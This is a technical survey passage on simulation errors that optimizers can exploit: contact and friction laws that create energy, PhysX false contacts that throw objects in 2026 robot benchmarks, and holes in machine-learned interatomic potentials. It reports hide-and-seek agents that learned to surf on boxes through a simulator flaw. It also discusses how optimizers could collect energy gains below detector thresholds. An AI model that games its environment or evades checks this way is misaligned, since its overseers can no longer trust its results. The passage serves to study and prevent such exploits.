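If the surfaces don't separate after the collision, the normal impulse contributes nothing to the first term, and friction contributes zero or less because it opposes any remaining sliding. The second term can only remove energy, so the collision can't add any. But if the program makes the surfaces separate, either to model a bounce or to correct an overlap, the first term can be positive, and this guarantee no longer holds.

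### Surfing on boxes

The hiders eventually learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it to the hiders' shelter.

Baker and colleagues explain that an agent moved by applying a horizontal force to itself instead of walking, and could do this whether or not it was touching the ground. If the agent held on to the box beneath it, the box moved with it.

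On a real box, a seeker's feet would push the box backward as the seeker pushed itself forward. If the seeker were also holding the box, these forces would cancel and neither would move. The simulator did not apply the backward push, so the seeker and the box accelerated together.

Any accurate integrator would reproduce this exploit. Energy balances because the agent's motor does work equal to the force on the agent times the distance it moves. The momentum comes from an outside force that the designers put into the model, and a variational integrator would account for that force too. Looking for unexplained momentum wouldn't identify the exploit, because the same outside force moves the agents across the floor in normal play.

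To stop seekers from riding on boxes, a designer would have to let agents push only when they are touching something, and have the simulator apply the opposite force to whatever they are standing on. In the published game, the hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building a shelter, although teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time.

### A bounce law that creates energy

A correctly programmed contact law can also create energy. Under the usual law for a bounce, which goes back to Newton, the surfaces separate at e times the speed at which they met, where e, the coefficient of restitution, is 1 for a perfect bounce and 0 for no bounce. This law never adds energy without friction, but in 1984 Thomas Kane pointed out that combining it with Coulomb friction can make a double pendulum gain energy when it hits a rough surface.

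A falling rod shows the same effect. The rod is uniform, 2 metres long, has a mass of 1 kilogram and leans at 45 degrees, with its lower end on the right. It is moving down at 1 metre per second and left at 0.6 metres per second, without spinning, when the lower end hits the ground. We can solve for the impulse that gives the lower end the upward speed e and stops it from sliding. For every value of e in the table, a friction coefficient of 0.4 is enough to prevent sliding, so Coulomb's law allows this solution.

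| Coefficient of restitution, e | Energy change without friction | Energy change with friction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +16.5% |
| 0.9 | −5.6% | +7.8% |
| 0.8 | −10.6% | 0 |
| 0.5 | −22.1% | −17.9% |

Friction should remove energy, but in every row the rod ends up with more energy than it would without friction. With e above 0.8, it has more than it started with.

The extra energy comes from treating the whole collision as a single impulse. The ground's upward push makes the rod spin, which swings the lower tip to the right, so friction has to push left to hold the tip in place. With e = 1, the friction impulse is 0.375 newton-seconds to the left. The tip moves left at 0.6 metres per second before the collision and is at rest afterwards, so its average velocity is 0.3 metres per second to the left. Multiplying the impulse by this average velocity gives 0.1125 joules of positive work by friction,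 on a rod that started with 0.68 joules.

In a real collision, friction would first push right until the tip stopped sliding, then push left to hold it still without doing work. The simple law leaves out this sequence and fixes the rebound speed in advance, whatever energy that takes. In 1990, William Stronge proposed defining restitution by energy instead, so that the normal force returns only a fraction e² of the energy it absorbed while the bodies were pressing together. If friction also follows the changing direction of sliding during the impact, the total energy can't rise.

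This calculation doesn't depend on the time step either, so a better integrator wouldn't change the energy gain. An optimizer that can shape a leg and choose how it lands could search for collisions like this one. Setting e to zero removes the risk but also prevents anything in the simulator from bouncing.

### Variational integrators with hard contact

Researchers have combined variational integrators with hard contact to get good energy behaviour between collisions and no overlap during them. Brüdigam and colleagues did this in maximal coordinates, where the program stores the position and orientation of every body, rather than only the robot's joint angles, and computes forces that hold the joints together. This creates more equations, but each one involves only a few neighbouring bodies, so the program can solve them efficiently.

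In *Dojo*, Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues (2022) built on this approach and improved the friction model and the solver. They compared their simulator with MuJoCo by dropping a model of the humanoid robot Atlas onto a flat floor. The table shows where the robot's feet ended up.

| Time step (s) | MuJoCo | Dojo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | simulation failed | 10⁻¹² mm above the floor |
| 0.01 | 28 mm below the floor | 10⁻⁷ mm above the floor |
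| 0.001 | 46 mm below the floor | 8 × 10⁻⁶ mm above the floor |

MuJoCo's overlap didn't shrink with the shorter time step, which suggests that it came mainly from its soft contact model, not the integrator. Dojo's advantage in this test therefore probably comes from its hard contact.

Another test compared how a box slides in two simulators, Dojo and MuJoCo. Many simulators replace Coulomb's friction limit, which is the same in every direction, with a four-sided approximation that is easier to compute. The approximation made the box drift sideways in both. With the exact limit, the box slid straight in Dojo but still turned slightly in MuJoCo.

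The energy test simulated a humanoid floating in space. Its motors applied random forces for one second, and then it moved freely for 100 seconds. Dojo conserved linear and angular momentum to the precision of the computer, and its energy oscillated slightly without drifting. MuJoCo's energy and momentum drifted at every time step size tested, from 0.001 to 0.1 seconds.

This test had no gravity, joint limits or contact, so it confirms the variational integrator's expected behaviour in free motion but doesn't show what happens to the energy when a foot hits the ground. Dojo's contact law doesn't model bounce, so by the calculation for hard contact it should only remove energy on impact. An optimizer could still benefit from the missing bounce, because a robot that should bounce on landing will stay on the ground in the simulator.

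Dojo's solver is another possible weakness. Problems involving hard contact with exact friction can have several solutions or be very hard to solve, and Howell and colleagues say they can't guarantee the solver will find one. They rarely had trouble in practice, but an optimizer may reach states they never tried. If the solver stops early, the contact forces may violate the law that makes the contact safe. They also left open whether controllers trained in Dojo would work better on real robots.

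Dojo's hard floor would have stopped Cheney's robots from sinking in. Dojo might not have stopped the ramps from passing through walls, because it could only handle simple shapes hitting flat surfaces. A body can also jump past a thin wall between two time steps without overlapping it at either one, which can't happen with a floor that fills all the space below it. Box surfing would still have worked in Dojo if the designers had given the agents the same force.

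### Error control through contact

CENIC, a more recent method by Kurtz and Castro, controls accuracy instead of conserving energy. Like the method in Sims's published simulator, it shortens the time step when the estimated error is too large. It estimates the error by comparing one full step with two half steps, and the user chooses how accurate the result must be. It also uses a soft contact model whose equations the solver can always solve, however long the step. As the user asks for more accuracy, the computed motion approaches the exact motion of the model.

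Kurtz and Castro tested energy conservation at contacts by dropping a simulated ball with no damping from a height of 1 metre and letting it bounce eleven times in ten seconds. The ball should have kept all its energy, but it lost an amount proportional to the time step with CENIC's standard method and to the square of the time step with a more accurate version. They still prefer the standard method because the more accurate one was 5 to 20 times slower when simulating 20 hard objects dropped into a bin. They argue that robotics rarely needs strict energy conservation.

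That is reasonable for many uses, but an optimizer might search for the collisions with the largest energy error. CENIC guarantees that this error shrinks as the accuracy setting gets stricter, but it doesn't guarantee that the error stays below a fixed limit or always has the same sign. Without contact, the standard method is a form of symplectic Euler, but the long-time energy theorem still doesn't apply because the time step changes.

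CENIC also checks only the error in positions. Velocities change so quickly in a collision that checking them would require very short steps, and skipping that check made simulations with many contacts about ten times faster. But kinetic energy depends on velocity. If the velocity is wrong by 1 metre per second during a step of 1 millisecond, the position is wrong by only about a millimetre, which an accuracy setting of 0.001 might accept.

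Error control did well in a difficult practical test, in which Kurtz and Castro replayed a remotely controlled robot's movements in simulation. The robot had dropped a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a bin, then tipped them onto a wire dish rack. With a fixed time step, simulated objects rattled or passed through each other until Kurtz and Castro cut the step to 1 millisecond, and the simulation then ran at about a fifth of real speed. With error control, the simulation had no visible faults and ran more than three times faster than real time. The simulated objects behaved similarly to the real ones, though they didn't follow exactly the same paths.

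Thin objects can still pass through each other in CENIC. A fast body can jump past a thin wall in both the full step and the half steps, so the two results match even though both missed the collision. Kurtz and Castro recommend an accuracy slightly finer than the smallest feature in the scene. An engineer can follow this advice for a fixed set of objects, but an optimizer that designs its own body could evolve parts too thin for the chosen accuracy.

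## A can thrown from a basket: contact error in 2026 robot benchmarks

Contact errors can also spoil a simulation when no optimizer is exploiting them. Robotics researchers often compare policies (here, trained neural networks that control robots) on benchmarks that measure how often they complete tasks in a simulator. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, audited five of these benchmarks with SimuGuard, a program that records the simulation at every time step. They found that the simulator often flung away an object that the robot had already placed correctly.

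In one episode of the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, a policy named LingBot-VA had to put a can in a basket. The benchmark uses NVIDIA's physics engine PhysX with a time step of 4 milliseconds. LingBot-VA placed the can in the basket and let go. The can was moving at 0.2 metres per second when its speed jumped to 22 metres per second within a single step, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

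The simulated can has a mass of 10 grams. If we ignore spin, its kinetic energy rose from ½ × 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0002 joules to ½ × 0.01 × 22² = 2.4 joules, about 12,000 times as much. Without air resistance, that would be enough to throw it 25 metres straight up.

### How a gap became an overlap

PhysX builds the can and the basket out of small convex pieces. To find the distance between two pieces, it uses a standard algorithm, GJK, which narrows down their closest points step by step. Along the way, GJK constructs triangles whose corners are differences between a corner of one piece and a corner of the other. A triangle with almost no area can cause numerical trouble, so PhysX replaces it with one of its edges. The version in RoboTwin, 5.3.1, does this whenever

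|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

where ab and ac are two sides of the triangle, measured in metres, and |ab × ac| is twice its area. The number on the right is the rounding precision of 32-bit arithmetic. But the left side depends on the size of the objects, so the test also rejects small triangles with a perfectly good shape, such as a right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres.

The thin basket wall is made of pieces small enough to produce such triangles. In the can's episode, GJK stopped early and returned two points that weren't the closest. PhysX then used the wrong face of one piece as the contact surface, added that piece's thickness to the gap and reversed the sign of the result. It therefore reported an overlap of 27.5 millimetres between two pieces that were 21 millimetres apart.

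The solver, the part of the engine that computes contact forces, then tried to remove the whole overlap in one step. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* warns that bodies created in an overlapping state may "explode" for this reason. Removing 27.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of about 7 metres per second, a third of what the can reached, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain the rest. This episode was extreme. Across 99 artifacts on the can task, the median overlap was 21.5 millimetres, which gives 5.4 metres per second by the same division, and the can's speed typically changed by 4.4 metres per second. A shorter step would throw the can out faster from the same overlap, as with other corrections that remove a fixed share of the overlap per step.

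### Replaying the episode with one change

To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues first had to reproduce each episode exactly. SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its random seed and applies the recorded motor commands from the first step. It can't start halfway, because PhysX doesn't restore a saved state exactly when bodies are touching. In 96 failed episodes, or 2.4 million steps, the replays matched every recorded number.

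They then repeated the replays with one setting changed 0.1 seconds before the first artifact, so everything up to that moment was identical. On the can task, LingBot-VA had 21 failures with an artifact. Limiting the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping bodies to 1 metre per second turned 18 of these into successes. Making the can ten times heavier turned 14 into successes. With more solver iterations, 12 succeeded, but the can still reached a median peak speed of 11 metres per second.

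NVIDIA's *Collision Behavior Guide* recommends all three changes to improve collisions in general. It also recommends a larger contact offset, the distance at which the engine starts to compute a contact. Here, however, reducing the offset from 10 millimetres to 1 fixed 19 of the 21 failures, because PhysX then ignored most of the distant pairs it had been handling incorrectly.

The most direct evidence comes from running PhysX's contact code outside the simulator. Given the recorded positions, the code returned all 20 false contacts that Zhou and colleagues had traced. With the much smaller threshold from a later version of PhysX, 2⁻⁴⁶, it returned none of them and still gave the correct depth for four real overlaps.

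In a separate stress test, the researchers examined how different engines remove an overlap. They placed the can at rest in 300 poses inside the basket, and in nearly all of them it overlapped the walls or floor by at least 5 millimetres. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 metre per second and travelled at least 4 centimetres. The speeds and distances are medians.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed (m/s) | Distance (cm) |
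|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 | 155 |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 | 73 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 | 200 |
| PhysX, separation limit 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 10 |
| PhysX, separation limit 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| MuJoCo, default settings | 5% | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| MuJoCo, faster overlap removal | 42% | 1.99 | 3.8 |

MuJoCo does better by default because it removes an overlap over about ten steps. These overlaps were real, so the test doesn't show that MuJoCo detects contacts more accurately. In another benchmark, MuJoCo reported a mug 243 millimetres deep in part of a microwave when its own distance function gave 1.4 millimetres. The mug left the gripper at only 1.6 metres per second.

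### How much the error changed the scores

The artifacts were concentrated in five tasks with thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA failed 44 of 260 episodes on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, only 12 of 146 failures did.

An artifact in a failed episode may not have caused the failure. When Zhou and colleagues applied the separation limit only to the thrown object, for 0.3 seconds around the artifact, 21 of the 40 failures became successes.

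RoboTwin's own scripted expert, which knows the exact position of every object, also failed in 22 starting scenes of the can task. Sixteen of those attempts contain the same kind of artifact, and 13 of the 16 succeeded when rerun with the separation limit. RoboTwin tests policies only on scenes where the expert succeeds, so the error also affected which scenes the benchmark used.

The researchers then changed the threshold in RoboTwin's copy of PhysX and ran new episodes, in which the policy could react to what happened. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes on the five tasks, compared with 89 in the original engine, and episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to zero. The rise in successes could be partly chance. On the 83 scenes that both runs shared, eight succeeded only in the repaired engine and two only in the original, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the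 time if the repair had no effect on success. A larger test with a second policy, HyVLA, gave more convincing results. Its successes rose from 179 to 196 of 200, and its episodes with an artifact fell from 30 to zero. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's score hardly changed.

Zhou and colleagues also report that the repaired engine ranks five policies in the same order as tests on a real robot, while the original engine wrongly ranks HyVLA first. But the ranking is fragile. HyVLA came fourth with 94 successes out of 100, and its 98% success rate in the larger test would have tied it for first.

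### Did the policies exploit the error?

The study tested policies that others had already trained, and the artifacts mostly made them perform worse. It doesn't show a policy that learned to use these artifacts.

Nineteen of LingBot-VA's successful episodes on the five tasks also contain an artifact. Sixteen of these are on the can task, where a thrown can may land back in the basket. Ten of the 19 became failures when replayed with the separation limit on the thrown object. That doesn't prove that the artifacts caused those ten successes, because the robot's recorded actions were responses to the original motion.

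An optimizer with a different goal could probably exploit the same error. If it were rewarded for moving the can as far as possible, for example, it would only have to find a way of putting the can down that triggers the false contact. Training has produced broadly similar exploits in simulators that are themselves neural networks. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports that policies trained in such simulators fell in all 80 test episodes outside them, although the simulators had predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes.

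### Why conserving energy in flight wouldn't help

The can moved less than a millimetre during the step that launched it, so the integrator could have added very little error to its motion. Once the can was in the air, an integrator that conserved energy perfectly would only have preserved the false 2.4 joules. Conserving momentum wouldn't have stopped the launch either. If the solver pushed the half-kilogram basket back with an equal impulse, the basket would recoil at about 0.4 metres per second and total momentum would be conserved.

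An energy-preserving integrator that included the contact forces would also need an energy function to describe them, and no energy function of position could describe the contact force in this episode. The false overlap appeared only when GJK started from data it had stored five steps earlier, so the force depended on the program's history as well as on the objects' positions.

Preventing overlaps altogether is more relevant. The energy-controlling integrator by You and colleagues is designed to work with barrier energies, which rise steeply as surfaces approach each other and can guarantee that bodies never overlap. Zhou and colleagues tested Rigid IPC, an older simulator with a similar guarantee, on 13 difficult collisions, and it produced no impossible speeds. In PhysX, a heavy cube landed on a light one, overlapped it by 32 millimetres and shot it out at 63 metres per second. The smaller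 threshold didn't help, because the cubes really did overlap. MuJoCo also passed all 13 tests, though it doesn't guarantee that bodies never overlap. Even that guarantee depends on the simulator measuring distances correctly, which PhysX failed to do in the basket.

### Checking every contact

A simulator can also check each contact as it happens. Hannaford, Ryu and colleagues (2002), in *Testing Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Enabled Systems*, did this for virtual objects felt through motorized handles like Gillespie and Cutkosky's. At each step, their program adds the power flowing into the virtual object to a running total:

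Eₙ = h(f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ)

Here f is the force and v is the velocity. If the total becomes negative, the virtual object has given out more energy than it received, and the program adds just enough damping to remove the excess. When a user touched a very stiff virtual block, the contact was unstable without this correction and settled after about 13 bounces with it.

The weakness is that a contact can create energy unnoticed until it has given back all the energy it lost earlier. Hannaford and colleagues therefore reset the total whenever the force had stayed near zero for 10 milliseconds, and the contact then settled after about eight bounces. In a robot simulator, an optimizer could exploit a single running total by dragging one foot to lose energy and then gaining up to the same amount from the other foot's contact. Keeping a separate total for each contact would prevent this. Such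 a check would have flagged the can's contact immediately, because it gave out 2.4 joules after absorbing almost nothing.

SimuGuard's detector applies a similar test to speeds. It looks for an object that has touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one 4-millisecond step. The object must then travel at least 4 centimetres and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container. To rule out ordinary causes, the detector keeps the event only if the object moves more than 1.5 times as fast as its fall would explain and at least 1.5 times as fast as anything the robot was using to push or carry it.

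These margins allow some false energy gains to go undetected. An object that falls 10 centimetres should reach 1.4 metres per second, but the detector does not flag it until it exceeds 2.1 metres per second, when it has more than twice the energy it should have. The detector also misses slow gains below 0.5 metres per second. On these benchmarks it checks the objects that the robot handles, so it could miss a robot that gains energy through its own feet. An optimizer could collect many small gains without triggering the detector.

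SimuGuard also raises false alarms. On the can task, five engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible, but on two other benchmarks fewer than a third of the flagged events were real errors. A reviewer who checked 200 episodes that SimuGuard hadn't flagged found one real error, a remote control stuck to an open gripper. On one benchmark, a simpler rule that flagged the highest speeds caught 65% of the real errors, while SimuGuard caught 84% at the same flag rate.

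Video is a poor substitute for these records because the can's speed jumped between two camera frames. In *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several methods of spotting physics errors in 1,000 clips, mostly from games. The best method was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Developers can also look for errors in a simulator before they train or test any robot. *PhyFu* (2023) describes a program that repeatedly alters a simulation's starting state and checks whether the result breaks a physical law. Testing an optimizer's best behaviour in an engine with different contact settings is also useful, but a failure there may not mean that the behaviour exploited an error. When Zhou and colleagues replayed LingBot-VA's recorded actions in the repaired engine, 27 of 197 successes without a flagged artifact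 became failures, because the new threshold slightly changed ordinary grasps too. Letting the policy react to those changes is a fairer test than replaying a fixed recording.

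## Learned energy functions that are conserved and wrong

Engineers write most physics simulators by hand, but a neural network can also learn a system's energy or forces from examples. Chemists rely heavily on such networks to estimate the potential energy V for any set of atomic positions, which they need to work out how atoms move or which arrangement is most stable. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation, gives good values but is slow to compute. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a network trained on many DFT results that estimates the energy far faster.

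Optimizers routinely use these networks to search for low-energy arrangements of atoms, because those are the stable ones. One common method, basin hopping, changes a structure at random, moves it to the nearest energy minimum, and then accepts or rejects the result as the next starting point. *Structural prediction of B18Y2 cluster* (2026) describes such a search for the most stable cluster of 18 boron and two yttrium atoms. The energies came from MACE, a widely used type of network, and the search reached a low-energy region after about 100 of its 300 steps. Because the search scores structures by the network's energy, a structure whose energy the network badly underestimates will look like a newly found stable one.

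### Forces from one energy function

A model is conservative if its forces are the downhill slope of a single energy function:

F = −∇V

The work such forces do along any path equals V at the start minus V at the end, so it is zero around a closed loop. If a network outputs only V and the program calculates the forces from the slope of V, this holds even before the network is trained.

Hamiltonian neural networks, which Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski proposed in 2019, apply the same idea to mechanics in general. The network takes the positions q and momenta p and outputs one number, H. The program computes the motion from the derivatives of H, so q changes at the rate ∂H/∂p and p at the rate −∂H/∂q. Training adjusts the network to fit these rates to the observed motion. A symplectic integrator then nearly conserves the learned H during simulation.

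Some recent networks skip the energy and output the forces directly. This is faster, because calculating the slope typically makes a model two to three times slower to run. But the forces may then not belong to any energy function. Suppose a network has to learn the forces on a mass of 1 that a spring of stiffness 1 pulls towards the centre of a table, and it makes a small sideways error:

Fₓ = −x + εy  
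Fᵧ = −y − εx

A mass circling clockwise at radius r has an energy of r² and gains 2πεr² on every turn. With ε = 0.004, the sideways force is only 0.4% of the spring's pull, but the energy grows by 2.5% per turn and about twelvefold in 100 turns. A mass circling counterclockwise loses energy, so an optimizer would only have to choose the direction. This calculation has no time step, so even a perfect integrator would reproduce the gain.

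Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, measured this effect in simulated liquid water. They trained two versions of the PET network on the same data, one conservative and one that predicted forces directly. They also tested ORB, a general-purpose direct-force model not trained on these data. They measured how far the forces were from conservative with a ratio that runs from 0 for conservative forces to 1 for forces with no conservative part. In the spring example, this ratio is almost exactly ε. The ratio was 0.004 for the direct version of PET and 0.015 for ORB.

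In a simulation that should have kept its energy constant, the direct version of PET heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), and ORB heated it ten times faster. At PET's rate, water that started at room temperature would pass 100 °C in about ten picoseconds. With the conservative version of PET, the temperature only fluctuated around its starting value.

Chemists often control unwanted heating with a thermostat, a rule that adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold a chosen temperature. Bigi and colleagues found that with the direct version of PET, a gentle thermostat left the water 13 degrees too hot. A strong one removed the excess heat but slowed the molecules' diffusion about fivefold. A thermostat that rescales all velocities together gave the right average temperature, but the oxygen atoms were 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4 degrees too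 cold. Large errors also remained when they adjusted the velocities to keep the total energy constant, so fixing the total energy is a poor substitute for deriving the forces from an energy function.

The paper recommends a network that outputs both an energy and direct forces. The simulation uses the fast direct forces and corrects them with the conservative forces every eighth step. On water, the results were practically the same as with conservative forces throughout, and the simulation ran only about 20% slower than with direct forces alone. But the forces are still not conservative between corrections, and these were ordinary simulations in which nobody was searching for motions that would exploit this.

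Direct forces also cause trouble in searches that have no time steps. A program that follows the forces downhill may loop indefinitely, because no energy has to keep falling. In tests by Bigi and colleagues, the less accurate direct-force model failed badly at finding a stable arrangement of water molecules. PET and ORB could reach one, although the remaining forces sometimes fluctuated so much that it was hard to decide when to stop.

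### Model error and integrator error

A conservative network and a symplectic integrator together keep the learned energy nearly constant, but the true energy can still change. Shankar (2026), in *Dynamical and Optimization Trade-offs of Levi-Civita Coordinates for Learned Close-Encounter Dynamics*, splits that change into two parts:

ΔH = Δ(H − H_θ) + ΔH_θ

A simulation that uses a learned energy function H_θ can change the true energy H in two ways. The integrator may not conserve H_θ exactly, and the model's error may differ between the start and end of a motion. A symplectic integrator keeps the integrator's error small, and shorter time steps reduce it further, but they don't reduce the change due to the model's error. For example, if the network overestimates the energy by 2 units at the start of a motion and by 5 at the end, a simulation that conserves H_θ perfectly loses 3 units of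 true energy.

Shankar tested this on a small body that passes very close to the mass it orbits, with a weak tidal force added. The program contained the exact formula for the main gravitational pull, so the network had to learn only the tidal force. Special coordinates removed the near-infinite force at the closest approach, so a symplectic integrator could handle the close pass well. The table shows the largest energy error in each run as a fraction of the starting energy. Every run used the same orbit and 400 steps.

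| Source of the tidal energy | Largest energy error |
|---|---|
| Exact formula | 0.000021 |
| Polynomial fitted by least squares | 0.000021 |
| Network trained on energies | simulation diverged |
| Network trained on forces | 1.12 |
| Network trained on both | 0.96 |
| Network trained in ordinary coordinates | 11.7 |

The most convincing comparison is with the polynomial model of the tidal energy. It was also fitted to data and used the same integrator and steps, but it had the right mathematical form and fitted almost perfectly. Its energy error fell to the integrator's own level, about 50,000 times below the best network's. In the network runs, the error in the learned potential also correlated with the energy error at 0.94. Shankar treats this as evidence that model error is the main cause, but not as proof that it is the only one. Wrong forces could also carry the body to places where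 the integrator is less accurate.

The failures were hard to predict from the training scores. The network trained on energies had a mean squared error of 5 × 10⁻⁸, yet its forces were typically wrong by 5% and in the worst case by 138%. Training on forces cut these figures to 0.35% and 7.4%, but the energy error stayed at about the size of the energy itself. Shankar used small networks on one artificial problem and could not explain why they failed, so larger networks may do much better, though the split into two terms holds for any network.

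### Holes

A search for low energy favours structures whose energy the model underestimates. *Optimal Autonomous MLIP Dataset Building* (Fletcher, Bartók and Pártay, 2025) describes the worst of these errors as "holes", regions where a model gives impossibly low energies to certain structures, usually ones with atoms much too close together. Real atoms repel each other very strongly at such distances. *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials* (Parackal, Armiento and Trybel, 2026) explains that such structures rarely appear in the training data because their energies are so high. The network therefore has to extrapolate, and nothing in its training prevents its predictions from being too low.

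Parackal and colleagues moved atoms step by step through a crystal of tungsten and nitrogen and compared the energies from several general-purpose networks with those from DFT. All the networks found the correct minimum, although none had seen this crystal in training. But when atoms nearly overlapped, the energies from SevenNet and CHGNet, and to a lesser extent ORB, fell when they should have risen steeply. An early MACE model had faults even where the atoms were a reasonable distance apart.

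Making a model conservative doesn't remove a hole. Suppose an atom falls into a hole that is 5 electronvolts deep (the electronvolt, or eV, is the usual unit of energy for atoms). It gains exactly 5 eV of kinetic energy and the learned total stays constant, so a check of energy conservation doesn't detect the hole. Conservation does stop an optimizer from collecting energy by repeating the trip, as it could with the sideways force on the table, because the atom must lose 5 eV of kinetic energy to climb out. But it doesn't protect a search for the most stable structure, which only has to enter the hole once.

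Energy models written by physicists can also have holes. Lehman and colleagues describe a team that used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms with such a model. The search put every atom at the same point, because the model gave that arrangement a very low energy. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, and the next search found a different impossible arrangement. Neither search used an integrator, because each only compared the energies of fixed arrangements.

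Whether a hole matters depends on its depth, its size and how the search moves. At a temperature T, the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where kT is about 0.026 eV at room temperature. A hole 1 eV below the true minimum would therefore dominate the results unless it occupied roughly 10¹⁷ times less space than the true minimum. An ordinary simulation may still never reach it, because the atoms would first have to cross a high energy barrier.

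A shallower hole in the energy function can be harmless in one calculation and cause problems in another. In *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead*, Hellyar, Salzbrenner and colleagues (2026) compared a small neural network with two hand-written models of lead. They used nested sampling, which starts from random arrangements of atoms and works down to the lowest energies. Only the network correctly predicted a change of crystal structure at around 15 gigapascals. One hand-written model put the change near 57 gigapascals, and the other never predicted it.

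However, when Hellyar and colleagues moved the sampled structures to the nearest energy minimum, many ended up with a few atoms only 1.3 to 1.7 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) apart. Neighbouring atoms in solid lead are normally about 3.5 Å apart. The researchers attribute this to a hole that was only a local minimum, not lower in energy than the real crystal. The nested sampling itself never produced such structures, so they conclude that the hole is too small to affect the predicted behaviour of lead. The sampling started with atoms at least 3 Å apart, which may have helped it avoid them. A different minimization program produced fewer impossible structures, so the choice of optimizer affects how often a search ends up in the hole.

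### Impossible molecules

Cărare, Thiemann and colleagues (2025), in *Global properties of the energy landscape*, looked for false minima systematically. For six small molecules, including ethanol, paracetamol and aspirin, they used DFT to map every stable shape they could find and the easiest routes between them. The maps contain 28 minima and 67 transition states, the highest points along those routes. The calculations took more than 100,000 hours of processor time.

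They then ran the same kind of search on seven types of learned potential, starting from 20 different shapes of each molecule. Each random change only rotated part of the molecule around a bond, and the structure then relaxed to the nearest energy minimum. This shouldn't make or break any bonds. They counted a result as unphysical if the pattern of bonds changed or if a hydrogen atom had more than one bond.

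Every learned potential tested had unphysical minima and missed more than half of the real transition states. The same search on GFN2-xTB, a simplified quantum-mechanical method with no neural network, found no unphysical structures, so the search method alone is unlikely to explain the unphysical minima.

More training data had a mixed effect. Three of the networks were originally trained only on simulations of each molecule's ordinary motion. On aspirin, MACE's average energy error was 2.2 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) for structures like those in its training data, but 492 meV for structures along the routes between minima. When Cărare and colleagues added some of these routes to the training data, the error along the routes fell to 15 meV. At low temperature, the predicted times for one change of shape in salicylic acid also improved by a factor of up to a million. But the searches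 found more unphysical minima. The researchers suggest that the extra data made the learned energy surface rougher. A model can therefore become more accurate on average and still have more false minima for an optimizer to find.

### Minima that vanish on checking

The false minima in molecules are easy to recognize because the bonds are wrong. Liu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, found a kind that looks plausible. In a crystal of lithium, germanium and sulfur, MACE has two minima with a barrier of about 12 meV per atom between them, where DFT has only one minimum. A researcher who used only MACE would wrongly report two stable structures and a transition between them.

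The cause is an error in the curvature of the network's energy function. At a true minimum, the energy curves upward in every direction. If the network makes it curve downward in one direction, the structure becomes unstable in the model and relaxes to a false minimum on one side or the other. Liu and colleagues took ten minima that three general-purpose networks had produced this way and relaxed each with DFT. Nine returned to the original structure. The tenth ended slightly farther away, but its crystal structure and energy matched the original, so it wasn't clearly a new state.

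These ten cases don't give a general failure rate, because the researchers deliberately searched near structures where a network predicted an instability. Three larger crystals had false instabilities but no false minima. The researchers tested a newer network, SevenNet-Omni, on three of the false instabilities, and it avoided all of them. But the study shows that a network can reproduce the real energy surface closely and still have minima that the real surface lacks. For one crystal, the curvatures from all three networks differed from a rescaled version of the DFT values by only about 3 to 4% overall, yet every network predicted that the structure was unstable.

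### Keeping the search where the model is reliable

One way to avoid holes is to measure how uncertain the model is. Fletcher and colleagues used a committee, a set of models that all fit the training data but may disagree elsewhere. They wanted to train a potential for magnesium at pressures up to 600 gigapascals, using structures found by nested sampling. Nested sampling is especially vulnerable to holes because it repeatedly discards the structure with the highest energy and replaces it with a modified copy of another. Once one structure falls into a hole, its copies soon replace the others.

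They therefore rejected any move if the committee's energies for the new structure had a standard deviation above 62.5 meV per atom. Forbidding short distances wouldn't have worked well, because high pressure does push atoms close together. Adding the hole structures to the training data wasn't practical either, because DFT calculations usually fail when atoms overlap that much.

The uncertainty limit stops the search near the edge of the hole, where DFT still works. In the first round with the limit, Fletcher and colleagues took only the last structure from each of 39 runs, calculated its energy with DFT, and retrained the model with these structures added to the original 1,100. This is active learning, in which searches run with the model determine which new data to collect. In the next round, only one of the 39 runs stopped because of high uncertainty. A different optimizer could still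 find holes that nested sampling didn't reach.

A committee of models can't detect an error that all its members share. Liu and colleagues compared MACE, CHGNet and M3GNet, which have different designs. When two of the three predicted that the energy curved upward in some direction, DFT confirmed this in 55 of 57 cases, but when two predicted a downward curve, DFT confirmed it in only 5 of 56. Even when all three predicted a downward curve, they were right in only 5 of 14 cases. The false barrier in the lithium crystal was also small, at about 12 meV per atom, a fifth of the uncertainty that Fletcher and colleagues allowed. Their limit suits deep false minima far from the training data, but it would probably miss shallow ones close to the data.

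Comparing models can still help when they make different mistakes. Parackal and colleagues found that a search with one version of MACE got stuck in a false minimum for a crystal of aluminium, titanium and nitrogen. They noticed this because other versions of MACE gave a different answer, and DFT confirmed that the minimum wasn't real. They recommend comparing models with different training data and, preferably, different designs.

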